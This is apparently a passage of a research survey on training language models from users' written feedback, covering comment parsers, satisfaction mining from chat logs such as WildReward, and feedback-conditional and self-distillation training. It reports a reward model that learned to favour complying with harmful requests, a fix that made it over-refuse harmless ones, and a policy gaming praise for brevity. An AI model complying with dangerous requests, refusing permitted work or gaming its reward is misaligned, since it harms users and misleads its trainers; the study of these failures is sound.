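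Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 real messages from a game in which one player, the customer, described flights to another. They assigned each customer a hidden set of preferences over eight flight features, then tested whether a model could infer them well enough to choose the best of three new flights. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. A model that used only the identity of the flight the customer meant was right 52.8% of the time, one that used only the wording was right 57.8% of the time, and one that used both was right 59.1% of the time. The researchers trained the models on most of the games and tested them on 91 chosen because the players had communicated best, so typical customers might be harder to interpret. Some messages also remained ambiguous. A customer who writes "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may be using the name to identify a flight that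 is attractive for other reasons.

The 73% above depends on the model of the speaker being right. If customers name the airline out of habit, whatever they value, their words carry no information about their preferences and the probability should have stayed at 50%. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, analyse this risk for robots that learn by watching people. A literal robot assumes that the person is simply pursuing a goal, while a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is acting to teach it. Milli and Dragan prove that treating a non-teacher as a teacher never works better than treating a teacher literally. First, the pedagogic robot cannot outperform the literal robot with a non-teacher, because the literal robot's strategy is by definition the best response to such a person. Second, the literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher,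 because teachers choose their behaviour to help it.

Their data, from sixty people moving through a simple grid, gave a stronger result. Some of these people had been told that a learner would study their route. The literal robot inferred the rewards at least as accurately as the pedagogic one, even from the people who were trying to teach. One likely reason is that only 70% of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of a non-teacher. This is indirect evidence about written feedback, since the robots learned from movements. The pragmatic learner also beat the literal one in the coloured-shapes game, but its assumptions suited its teachers, whereas a parser for chatbot feedback would have to deal with people who are teaching, venting or just asking for a better answer.

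One remedy is to infer what kind of speaker wrote the comment. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, 99 people guided mushroom-picking tourists. When a tourist was visiting a single patch, the guides mostly said which mushroom to take. When tourists would go on to unknown patches, the guides mostly described what makes a mushroom good. A listener could therefore use the form of a message to estimate how widely the guide meant it to apply. A model that did this earned an average of 0.94 points per future choice, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. Two listeners with fixed assumptions about how far ahead the guide was planning earned 0.83 and 0.91. However, the guides chose their messages from drop-down menus, so the model never had to work out what a sentence meant.

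### A language model as the interpreter

The parser in the coloured-shapes game recognised colours, shapes and corners from hand-written lists of words, which would be useless outside that game. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) replaces the lists with a language model. In the paper's main experiment, an agent takes ten steps across a grid containing household objects, and a person who can see the correct path comments on the route. The language model, GPT-4o, receives the comment, the squares the agent visited and the positions of the objects.

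The language model first classifies the comment's intent, for example as an evaluation, an instruction or a description of the goal. This matters for a comment such as "to the left of the lamp is good", which could praise a step the agent took or recommend one it missed. The model then returns a list of squares, each with a reward of 1 if the comment implies that the square is on the path and 0 if not. The output format is fixed so that the training program can use the list.

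Each square starts with an estimated 50% chance of being on the path. One positive label raises this to 75% and one negative label lowers it to 25%, so a single misread comment can redirect the agent. If a second comment contradicts the first, the estimate returns to 50%.

The researchers recruited 26 people, mostly university students, who gave 772 pieces of feedback. Each run lasted four rounds. Some participants commented freely, and others first read advice on how to phrase their comments. For comparison, participants in other runs chose the better of two routes or gave an overall verdict such as "it is horrible". The system converted each verdict into a sentiment score and applied it to every square on the route.

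| Feedback | Runs | Runs in which the agent learned the exact path |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of an overall verdict | 41 | 0% |
| Choice between two routes | 56 | 0% |
| Comments without phrasing advice | 45 | 0% |
| Comments with phrasing advice | 51 | 25.5% |
| Correct reward for every visited square (simulated) | 50 | 25.0% |

The average number of wrong steps, a less demanding measure than finding the exact path in four rounds, shows a similar pattern. With phrasing advice, comments reduced it to about a third of its starting value, significantly lower than with route choices or sentiment. Without the advice, comments did clearly better than sentiment and about as well as route choices.

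After one round, advised comments even did better than correct rewards for every square the agent had visited. Unlike those rewards, a person's comments could cover squares it had never tried.

The comparison with sentiment is better evidence that targets matter than it is for any particular way of finding them. It does not show that language models beat the method of Sumers and colleagues, because that method scores each part of a message separately and looks for its target, while here the participants gave one verdict and the system spread it over the whole route.

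### Telling people how to phrase feedback

Without advice, participants often referred to things the language model had no information about. One wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the agent's task was to discover where the path and the star were. Another told the agent to return to its first attempt, which was not in the prompt.

The two-paragraph advice told people not to compare routes, mention the path or the star, or give directions such as "turn right later". It asked them instead to identify places by step number or nearby furniture and explain which were good or bad. One participant then wrote, "Go above the clock and then through the toilet." Comments averaged about 17 words with or without the advice.

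Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that the advice increased the accuracy of the labels by 19.1%, to 70.6%, which left about three in ten wrong. These errors include both the parser's mistakes and participants' misjudgments of the route, because the researchers compared the labels with the true path and not with what each person meant.

Other measures suggest the comments did become easier to interpret. When the researchers gave the same comments to five language models, the share of labels that at least three models produced rose from 48.5% to 73.3%. Agreement between people who commented on the same room also roughly doubled, to 0.22 on a scale where 1 means their comments produced identical labels. It stayed low partly because people mentioned different squares.

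The advice reduced errors about as much as switching to a much better language model. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, interpreted the comments, the agent finished with an average of 6.7 wrong steps from unadvised comments and 4.7 from advised ones. With Sonar-reasoning, the strongest, the averages were 4.5 and 2.3. Today's models may handle loose phrasing better, but no model can locate a star that is missing from its input.

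That also means the system was partly at fault. A comparison with an earlier attempt is good feedback, and a parser could use it if it had access to the earlier attempts. Developers can instruct hired raters, but chatbot users are unlikely to read two paragraphs of instructions before complaining. For these users, developers would do better to give the parser more of the conversation.

The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm and an agent that turns a Rubik's Cube, using about ten comments for each. The method learned faster than one based on preferences, but one of the researchers wrote the feedback, so these tests provide little evidence about ordinary raters.

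### From small worlds to open-ended text

The designers of all these worlds knew a short list of features or positions in advance, but open-ended text has no such list. Before a parser can credit an answer for its "clear opening", someone has to define clarity as a feature and decide how to recognise it. Some preferences may not break down into features at all. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers a football to a basketball but has no general views on the colour, size or bounciness of balls. Their method of swapping unmentioned features is also much harder to apply to text. Swapping the weights of two mushrooms only requires swapping two numbers, but swapping the clarity of two answers means rewriting both without changing anything else.

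In the small worlds, the researchers had also assigned the preferences or drawn the path themselves, so they could measure how well a system recovered them. Nobody has such an answer key for what a nurse values in a medical answer. *PragReST* (2026), which covers training language models to infer unstated meaning, similarly notes that a program can check mathematics or code, but the right reading of a remark often depends on the speaker's goals and on social expectations. It also reports that language models still struggle with such inferences, though the studies it cites date from 2023 to 2025 and cover older models.

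Matching a comment to a part of the output is the step that transfers most easily. In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer and quotes the passages it praises or faults. Each token (a word or piece of a word) gets +1 in a praised passage, −1 in a faulted one and 0 elsewhere. A reward model learns to produce critiques and passages for new answers, and the policy then trains on the token rewards.

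On a summarisation task, this method scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 0.262 for standard training with a single score. It scored 0.286 when people wrote the feedback instead of GPT-4o, which suggests that human comments on ordinary text can be converted into useful token rewards.

Reliability fell as the tasks became more open-ended. Human reviewers approved the reward model's output in 94% of cases for code, 86% for summaries and 82% for open-ended questions. The reward model also had trouble reproducing GPT-4o's negative labels. For code, its precision was 0.84 and its recall 0.71. For open-ended questions, its precision was 0.46 and its recall 0.22, so more than half of the tokens it labeled negative were ones GPT-4o had not, and it missed most of the tokens GPT-4o had labeled negative. The 82% approval rate does not show how often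 a parser would understand a nurse, because the reviewers were checking critiques that the reward model had written itself, not its interpretation of a rater's feedback.

Rewards for passages also can't represent a complaint about something missing. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. The passages marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which are not the problem. A policy trained on these labels would learn to avoid those phrases and would get no reward for mentioning the worry. The nurse could easily make a similar complaint, such as that the chatbot never asked the child's weight.

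The token rewards also lose the uncertainty that the regression recorded. After "good job", both weights in the coloured-shapes game still had a high variance, but *Text2Grad* gives a faulted passage −1 whether its link to the critique is obvious or a guess. Lin and colleagues suggest using this kind of uncertainty to decide when to ask the user a question. A parser could then accept "the dose is wrong" and ask the nurse only what "not bad" refers to, which would take much less of the nurse's time than confirming every interpretation.

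## The case for turning conversations into ratings

Asking people what a comment like "not bad" refers to works only if they are willing to answer. Most chatbot users never agreed to rate anything, but they complain, correct mistakes and occasionally say thank you while trying to get something done. Some researchers therefore give up on careful interpretation and use a language model to assign a rough level of satisfaction to each message a user writes after an answer. They expect the number of ratings, and the range of people behind them, to make up for the lost detail.

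*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If one message in a hundred contained a judgement, users would be giving 180 million judgements a week. The users are also varied. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of active users had typically masculine first names, but by June 2025 the figure was 48%, and use was growing faster in poorer countries. Users are still not representative of people in general, since people under 26 sent nearly half of all adults' messages.

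### Early evidence from chat logs

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) was an early attempt to collect this feedback. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback.

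| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The first four categories count as negative. Two people who labelled some of the same conversations agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. Feedback was less than half as common in a similar dataset from 2019, even though its chatbot made plenty of mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally.

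They then gave the five categories to Mixtral, an open language model, and asked it to find the feedback. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human annotations, a precision of only 0.43, though it never confused praise with criticism. The categories were essential. When the researchers asked Mixtral without them to find any text that revealed the user's satisfaction and score it from 1 to 5, it returned 693 passages, and none matched. Many were users' original requests, written before there was any answer to judge.

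Across the whole collection, the category-based method extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with around 15 negative ones for every positive one. This imbalance makes sense because correcting a chatbot, unlike thanking it, may get the user a better answer.

### A four-point scale from follow-up messages

The most developed version of the approach is WildReward, a reward model trained on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *WILDREWARD*). The researchers first used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to classify a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a smaller sample that the researchers read themselves, 86% of the neutral messages were unrelated new requests, and the rest were questions that followed on from the answer.

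For the full dataset, gpt-oss-120b sorted messages into five categories, and the researchers gave four of them a score.

| Category | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, that's not what I need." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | None |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
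| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The model is supposed to choose "neutral" when it lacks strong evidence either way, and the researchers drop neutral messages from the training data. This discards most of the messages to keep guesses out of the rest.

To recover some of the lost approval, the researchers assumed that praise often applies to more than the latest answer. They relabelled a neutral message as positive if it was close in meaning to a positive one within two turns of it. This added about 12,310 examples and increased the positive group by 29%. The assumption held in 18 of the 20 examples they checked, but with such a small sample the true error rate could be as high as 30%.

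The result was a dataset of about 186,000 rated answers. The researchers looked at 100 of them and found little noise.

However, when a message is unclear, the prompt also allows gpt-oss-120b to grade the answer itself instead of defaulting to "neutral", marking a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Such a label records the judge model's opinion and contains no feedback from the user. Peng and colleagues don't say how many labels were produced this way, but their totals suggest a lot. The mining figures imply about 42,000 positive and 131,000 negative labels before mining, or one positive for every three negatives. In the sample of 10,000, where the prompt did not allow the model to grade answers, there was one positive for every 17 negatives.

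### Training on ordered ratings

The reward model takes the conversation so far, the latest request and the answer, together called $x$. It estimates three probabilities: that the rating $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The training method, ordinal regression, treats these as three yes-or-no questions and adds up the penalties for getting them wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k\mid x) + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

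The indicator $\mathbb{1}(y>k)$ is 1 if the rating is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the user's message was a correction, so $y$ is 2. The correct values are 1, 0 and 0. The loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 − ln 0.9, or about 1.13, and most of it comes from the 0.6, which should have been low.

To score a new answer, the model adds the probabilities to 1:

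$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k\mid x)$$

In the example, the model's expected rating is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. Unlike a reward learned from comparisons, this score has a fixed meaning, so a developer can use it to reject two answers when both are bad.

Each step up the four ratings adds the same amount to the score, although the loss doesn't require the ratings to be equally far apart. A policy trained on the score would therefore gain as much by turning a rejection into a correction as by turning an interested follow-up into a thank-you, even though nothing in the users' messages supports spacing the ratings equally.

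### Benchmarks and the number of users

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models, most trained on large sets of human or model preferences. The figures below are percentages for the larger, 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward.

| Test | WildReward-8B | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
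| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward came first on two tests, both of which reward attention to facts. The hard version of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style. The researchers think WildReward does well on it because users complain about long answers that are wrong. That is plausible, but gpt-oss-120b's own grades could have the same effect. WildReward also starts from Qwen3, a newer base model than its rivals used, so its training data may not fully explain these results.

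Its scores were well calibrated too. On average, its confidence that one answer was better than another differed from its accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, compared with almost 9 for ArmoRM, one of the conventional models.

Experiments on user diversity test the claim about the range of people more directly. Peng and colleagues built pairs of datasets of the same size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the reward model trained on more users consistently did better. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues found that conversations from 1,268 users produced a better chatbot than a similar amount of data from 10 heavy users. Neither experiment shows why having more users helped. Ten heavy users probably ask about fewer subjects than a thousand occasional ones, so the benefit could come from more varied questions rather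 than more varied judgements. Whether feedback from conversations reliably improves chatbots at all is also disputed.

### Complaints about correct refusals

When a chatbot refuses to help with something dangerous, the person who asked is often annoyed and writes something like "You didn't answer my question." The classifier labels this message as negative, which correctly describes the user's mood but is the wrong rating for the answer, because the chatbot was right to refuse.

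Peng and colleagues added a step to catch complaints about refusals of harmful requests. For every answer with a negative label, gpt-oss-120b checks whether the chatbot refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. If both are true, the complaint counts as unjustified. Refusals of harmless requests keep their negative labels. This step fixed about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

The researchers then retrained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward without this step, without the mining step, and without either. They tested each version on pairs of answers from the normal level of RM-Bench. Some pairs answered a harmful request, where the refusal was better, and others answered a harmless one, where the helpful reply was better.

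| Training data | Accuracy where refusing was right | Accuracy where answering was right | Accuracy on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 90.4% | 72.0% | 79.3% |
| No refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% | 80.0% |
| No mining | 68.3% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Neither step | 39.7% | 95.5% | 77.0% |

A score of 28.5% is well below chance, which suggests the model had learned to score the harmful answer higher rather than just become confused about refusals. It did so in more than two thirds of cases, so a policy trained on its scores would be rewarded for complying with dangerous requests.

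This is a clear example of systematic error. A few hundred mistakes spread at random over 186,000 labels would probably have made no visible difference, but these all concerned one kind of output and erred in the same direction. Refusals of harmful requests are rare, and hardly anyone expresses thanks for one, so complaints were probably most of the feedback the model had on them. The damage was also easy to miss, because accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly and a random check of 100 labels would usually include none of the faulty ones.

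The size of the effect is uncertain. Accuracy on refusals was higher when both steps were removed than when only the refusal check was removed, which is hard to explain except as variation between training runs or an interaction between the steps. The paper is also unclear about whether the retrained model saw the 572 complaints with their original labels or didn't see them at all. The researchers' explanation, that the uncorrected labels trained the model against refusals, is possible only if the model saw those labels.

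The fix also made the model too likely to refuse. It picked the helpful reply to a harmless request only 72% of the time, down from 97%. The fix came from a language model applying the researchers' definition of harm, not from users. A better parser wouldn't have helped, because the parser had already interpreted the complaints correctly. Someone had to decide in advance that the users' verdict shouldn't count on this subject, and developers can do this only for problems they already know about.

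### What counts as approval

Other methods define approval and disapproval differently. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort follow-up messages from WildChat into four types: new requests, repeated attempts with feedback, repeated attempts without feedback, and praise. Praise made up 1.25% of all user messages. The two kinds of repeated attempt together made up 31% of all user messages and 43% of follow-ups. WildReward, using a later version of the same collection, found only 17% of follow-ups to be negative.

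Much of this gap probably comes from differing definitions. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then asks how different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as a repeated attempt with feedback, and their method has the model rewrite the first answer and learn to prefer the new version. Under WildReward's rules, the same question would be neutral, or positive if the user sounded enthusiastic. Jin and colleagues' classifier also receives only the user's two requests, not the answer between them. It labels "give me 20 more" as a repeated attempt, though the user might want more because the first 20 were good.

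Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) looked at tone instead in *Reading Between the Lines*. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate the sentiment of each follow-up message in about 36,000 turns from 372 Google software developers using an internal coding assistant. They converted the five possible ratings, from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive", to scores from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, while developers had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns.

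The main difficulty was that developers often paste in error messages, which are full of words like "failed" and "fatal". The sentiment model classified many of these as anger. Nam and colleagues therefore used a second prompt to remove the error messages and rated only what the developer had written. This measures tone better, but it may discard the best evidence that the assistant's code didn't work.

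The simplest method is a list of keywords. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses one to help an assistant learn which of a user's stored preferences to apply. Words such as "redo" and "incorrect" score −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue" score up to +1. If the user changes the subject, the rule shrinks the score, because the message is then weaker evidence about the previous answer. This needs no extra language model, but it has the same weakness as VADER's word list. "Continue" can mean that the user is pleased, or that the answer stopped mid-sentence.

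The researchers tested how much the choice of keywords mattered by rerunning the learning process on saved conversations. Removing half the negative keywords changed nothing, which suggests that the removed words rarely came up. Adding unreliable keywords roughly doubled the size of the adjustments the assistant had learned for each user and pointed them in a very different direction.

These methods also differ in how thoroughly the researchers checked them against people.

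| Method | Counts as approval | Counts as disapproval | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Thanks or confirmation | Rephrasing, correcting or asking for clarification | 58 of 134 flagged passages matched human annotations |
| Peng and colleagues | Thanks or an enthusiastic follow-up | Rejecting or correcting | Researchers inspected 200 early labels and 100 final ones |
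| Jin and colleagues | Praise | A repeated attempt | None reported for the message types |
| Nam and colleagues | Positive tone | Negative tone | 75% of labels matched those of two researchers |
| Hao and colleagues | "Thanks", "continue" | "Redo", "incorrect" | None, because a language model played the users |

The check by Nam and colleagues is the most informative. Two of them independently labelled 50 turns from each category, with a kappa of 0.72, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The sentiment model matched the final label for 85% of negative turns, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. If the turns were grouped by the sentiment model's own labels, a quarter of those it called neutral contained a judgement. Because neutral turns were so common, that would be about 19% of all turns, more than twice as many as the method flagged.

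Even a correct rating discards most of what the user wrote. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which trains models on follow-up messages without converting them into ratings, describes a user who replies, "I said YES or NO only." Its method uses that message to identify the words in the answer that broke the instruction, whereas WildReward would record a rating of 2.

### Silence, engagement and politeness

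Jin and colleagues note that people often end the conversation once they have what they need, so the final answer, which may be the best one, gets no follow-up to classify. A dataset of follow-up messages will therefore overrepresent failures.

Developers could look at other behaviour, such as whether the user copied the answer, but a user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. Users often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from a casual chat.

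Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, whether they get factual answers or casual replies, and dissatisfied users never copy either. If satisfied users copy factual answers 90% of the time, then out of 100 users, 7 satisfied and 30 dissatisfied users don't copy, so a user who doesn't copy has only a 19% chance of being satisfied. If satisfied users copy just 5% of casual replies, that chance is 69%. This is so close to the original 70% that not copying is almost no evidence of dissatisfaction.

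Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate satisfaction and another to estimate the inclination to act. They prove that the method is unbiased if the probabilities it assigns are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the logs record only how often users copied an answer. A copy rate of 3.5% is equally consistent with 70% of users being satisfied and 5% of those copying the answer, or 5% being satisfied and 70% of those copying it. The tests used datasets with known ratings and simulated which users would act, so they don't establish whether the method can distinguish these cases in practice.

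A long conversation is ambiguous too, since it may reflect interest or dissatisfaction. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that satisfaction fell as conversations about code grew longer and users spent more of their time fixing errors. In creative work, a long exchange may be a good sign. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) found that drifting from the original goal was associated with dissatisfaction in troubleshooting, but that such measures of efficiency revealed little about brainstorming.

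Politeness can hide a bad experience. In an example from Gooding and Grefenstette, an assistant takes too long and repeatedly fails to identify a television episode. The user gives up, changes the subject and finally writes, "Nope, I got to go. Thanks for talking to me." A keyword rule would count the thanks as approval.

Gooding and Grefenstette asked users themselves to rate about 2,100 conversations, which gave a firmer basis for testing. Given two conversations, a language model that read the full transcripts picked the one with the higher rating 70% of the time. A second model was given no text, only measures such as the delays between turns and how much each message differed from the previous one, and it was right 68% of the time. Combining the two raised accuracy to 80%. Much of the evidence about satisfaction is therefore in how a conversation unfolds, and a classifier that reads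 one message at a time will miss it.

Without ratings like these, it is hard to know which satisfaction classifier to believe. In OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT users' satisfaction, positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). In WildReward's sample, negative messages were 17 times as common as positive ones. The users and dates differ, but a gap this large suggests that the two classifiers were measuring different things. Human labels may not settle the question. When people judged the quality of interactions in 149 WildChat conversations, they agreed little (kappa = 0.13), according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's research.

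Asking users directly would show whether they were satisfied, but not whether they had good reason to be. If a clearly written answer gives a parent the wrong dose for a fever medicine, the parent may still sincerely reply "Perfect, thank you," and WildReward would rate the answer 4.

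## The case for training on the text itself

A rating of 4 for "Perfect, thank you" contains no information about what the parent liked, and a finer scale would help only a little. Some researchers think comments shouldn't be converted into numbers at all. *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on training recommendation systems, gives the general reason: unlike a reward, written feedback can identify errors and suggest improvements. The alternative is to train the policy on the words themselves, so that nobody has to assign a number to "not bad".

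### What a number leaves out

Luo and colleagues give three reasons for abandoning scalar rewards, which are single numbers. First, scalar rewards lose information, as when complaints about redundancy and about typos both become 0.8. Second, users often write ambiguous comments that mix praise with criticism or just express a feeling, as in "I'm so happy", and any number for such a comment is partly arbitrary. The nurse's comment on the fever medicine scored −0.07, −0.77 or −1, depending on how the designer combined its parts. Third, when a model trains on several kinds of task at once, rewards run higher in some subjects than in others and skew the learning, because praise is easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a hard programming task.

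GRPO, a common training algorithm, partly solves the problem of uneven scales. It has the policy write several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it matters less that some questions are easier than others. But as *MulFeRL* (2026) describes, if every answer in the group fails, they all score 0, none is above average, and the policy learns nothing from the question. A comment on each failed answer could still show which one was nearly right and what to change.

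### Asking for praise

Luo and colleagues propose a feedback-conditional policy, a language model that takes a comment and a question and writes an answer that would receive that comment. Each training example gives the comment, then the question, and the model learns to reproduce the answer the comment was about. From the nurse's remark, it would learn what an answer looks like when the opening is clear and the dose is wrong. Nobody has to label the remark as good or bad. When the model is in use, a favourable comment such as "Correct and clear" goes before each question, and the model writes an answer to match.

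If training works perfectly, the probability of an answer $y$, given a question $x$ and a comment $c$, is

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the chance that a rater would write comment $c$ about answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Suppose the starting model gives the right dose 20% of the time. Nurses write "The dose is right" on 60% of the answers with the right dose and, through carelessness, on 5% of the others. Then 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of all answers have the right dose and get this comment, while 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% get it without having the right dose. A policy asked for an answer that would get this comment therefore gives the right dose 12/16 = 75% of the time.

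Comments that mix praise and criticism are useful to this method, though they are hard to place on a rating scale. Luo and colleagues compare the method to an image generator that learns from pictures of a banana on a table and of a man surfing, and can then draw a surfing banana. Similarly, a policy could learn about clear openings from one flawed answer and correct doses from another, then write an answer with both when asked. Their experiments don't isolate this effect.

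In a second stage, the policy answers new questions with a favourable comment in the prompt. A reviewer comments on the answers, and the policy trains on them with the reviewer's comments. If the prompt contained "correct and clear" but the reviewer wrote "clear but wrong", the new example corrects what the policy has learned about which answers earn the first comment.

An earlier version of this idea worked with fixed phrases but not with free text. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) converted a toxicity score into five phrases, from "Lowest Toxicity" to "Maximum Toxicity", and trained a model to write text that fitted each one. When they asked for the lowest level, toxicity was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.148 for a similar method that used newly invented symbols for the five levels. Both methods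 learned from the same kind of score, so the model probably benefited from having learned the words' meanings in earlier training. But training on unrestricted comments that GPT-3.5 wrote about summaries produced no improvement. The researchers suspected that the comments were too inconsistent, because GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary.

### A tie with scalar training

Luo and colleagues tested their policy on reasoning problems, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, stood in for the raters. It gave each answer a score from 0 to 10 and wrote two comments, one in the style of an ordinary user and one in the style of a professional reviewer. The new policy trained on the reviewer-style comments, and GRPO trained on the scores. A simpler method, rejection sampling, trained only on correct answers. The table gives average accuracy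 in per cent.

| Training | Signal | Five maths tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | Right or wrong | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional, first stage | Comments | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | Scores | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | Both of the above | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | Comments | 38.7 | 47.8 |

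The full method beat the best scalar method by 0.3 points in each column, effectively a tie. But the policy had clearly learned to respond to the comments. On one maths test, it scored 68.5% when the prompt contained a favourable comment and 17.1% when it contained a very negative one. The starting model scored 63.8%. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, the policy included code in 74.3% of its answers, compared with 22.7% when the comment was favourable.

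A tie is a good result for a new method, but it is weak evidence about whether scores lose valuable information. The prompt limited GPT-5-nano's reviewer summary to adjectives and adverbs and prohibited any mention of where an answer went wrong, which ruled out comments such as "The dose is wrong." The comments therefore lacked the detail that is supposed to make text better than a number.

The process still used scores and filters. The researchers used GPT-5-nano's scores to pick out the favourable comments that the policy would aim for. For the first stage, they chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, which required an answer key. They also found that when they asked for concise answers, the policy could receive praise for brevity and keep shortening its answers until training became unstable. They stopped this by removing comments about length from the requests.

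The method also worked with the simulated users' comments, which were much vaguer, such as "You are a genius! You have all my respect." In a smaller experiment, training on these comments led to an average maths score of 32.8, compared with 35.3 for reviewers' comments and 27.0 without training. Real users' comments might be less helpful, because GPT-5-nano had the correct final answer in its prompt when it simulated the users, while a parent who praises a chatbot's answer about a dose usually can't check it.

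### Learning from a reply in hindsight

A feedback-conditional policy needs a favourable comment in its prompt every time someone uses it, but self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, removes that need. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the methods differ because a feedback-conditional policy treats a comment as a goal, while self-distillation treats it as evidence about whether an answer achieved the user's goal.

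*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* applies self-distillation to ordinary conversations. Language models can often correct an answer after a user complains about it, and this method trains them to give the better answer in the first place.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method adds this reply to the original prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The same model then recalculates the probability of each token in the answer it has already given. For token $y_i$, with $u$ as the user's reply, the training signal is

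$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, u, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

As an invented example, suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.60 and the comma after it 0.80, and that the reply changes these to 0.70 and 0.04. The signal is +0.15 for "YES" and −3.00 for the comma. Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, so the model will tend to stop after one word. A low rating for the whole answer would also have penalized "YES", even though the user wanted that word.

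An older method also took its signal from a model's own probabilities, but converted them into a score. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025) wrote lists of positive and negative replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" They rewarded an answer according to how much more likely the positive replies were than the negative ones, using a language model's probabilities. No user had to reply, so the reward measured the model's predictions of how users would reply, whereas self-distillation uses what a particular user wrote. Self-distillation is also fairly simple to run. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which applies it to saved chats, notes that this version needs no new answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or reward model.

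The main experiments in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* used about 50,000 replies from 14,000 conversations in WildFeedback, a filtered part of the WildChat logs. The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the overall quality of answers, IFEval checks whether they follow instructions, and the hard prompts in ArenaHard cover maths and coding.

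| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
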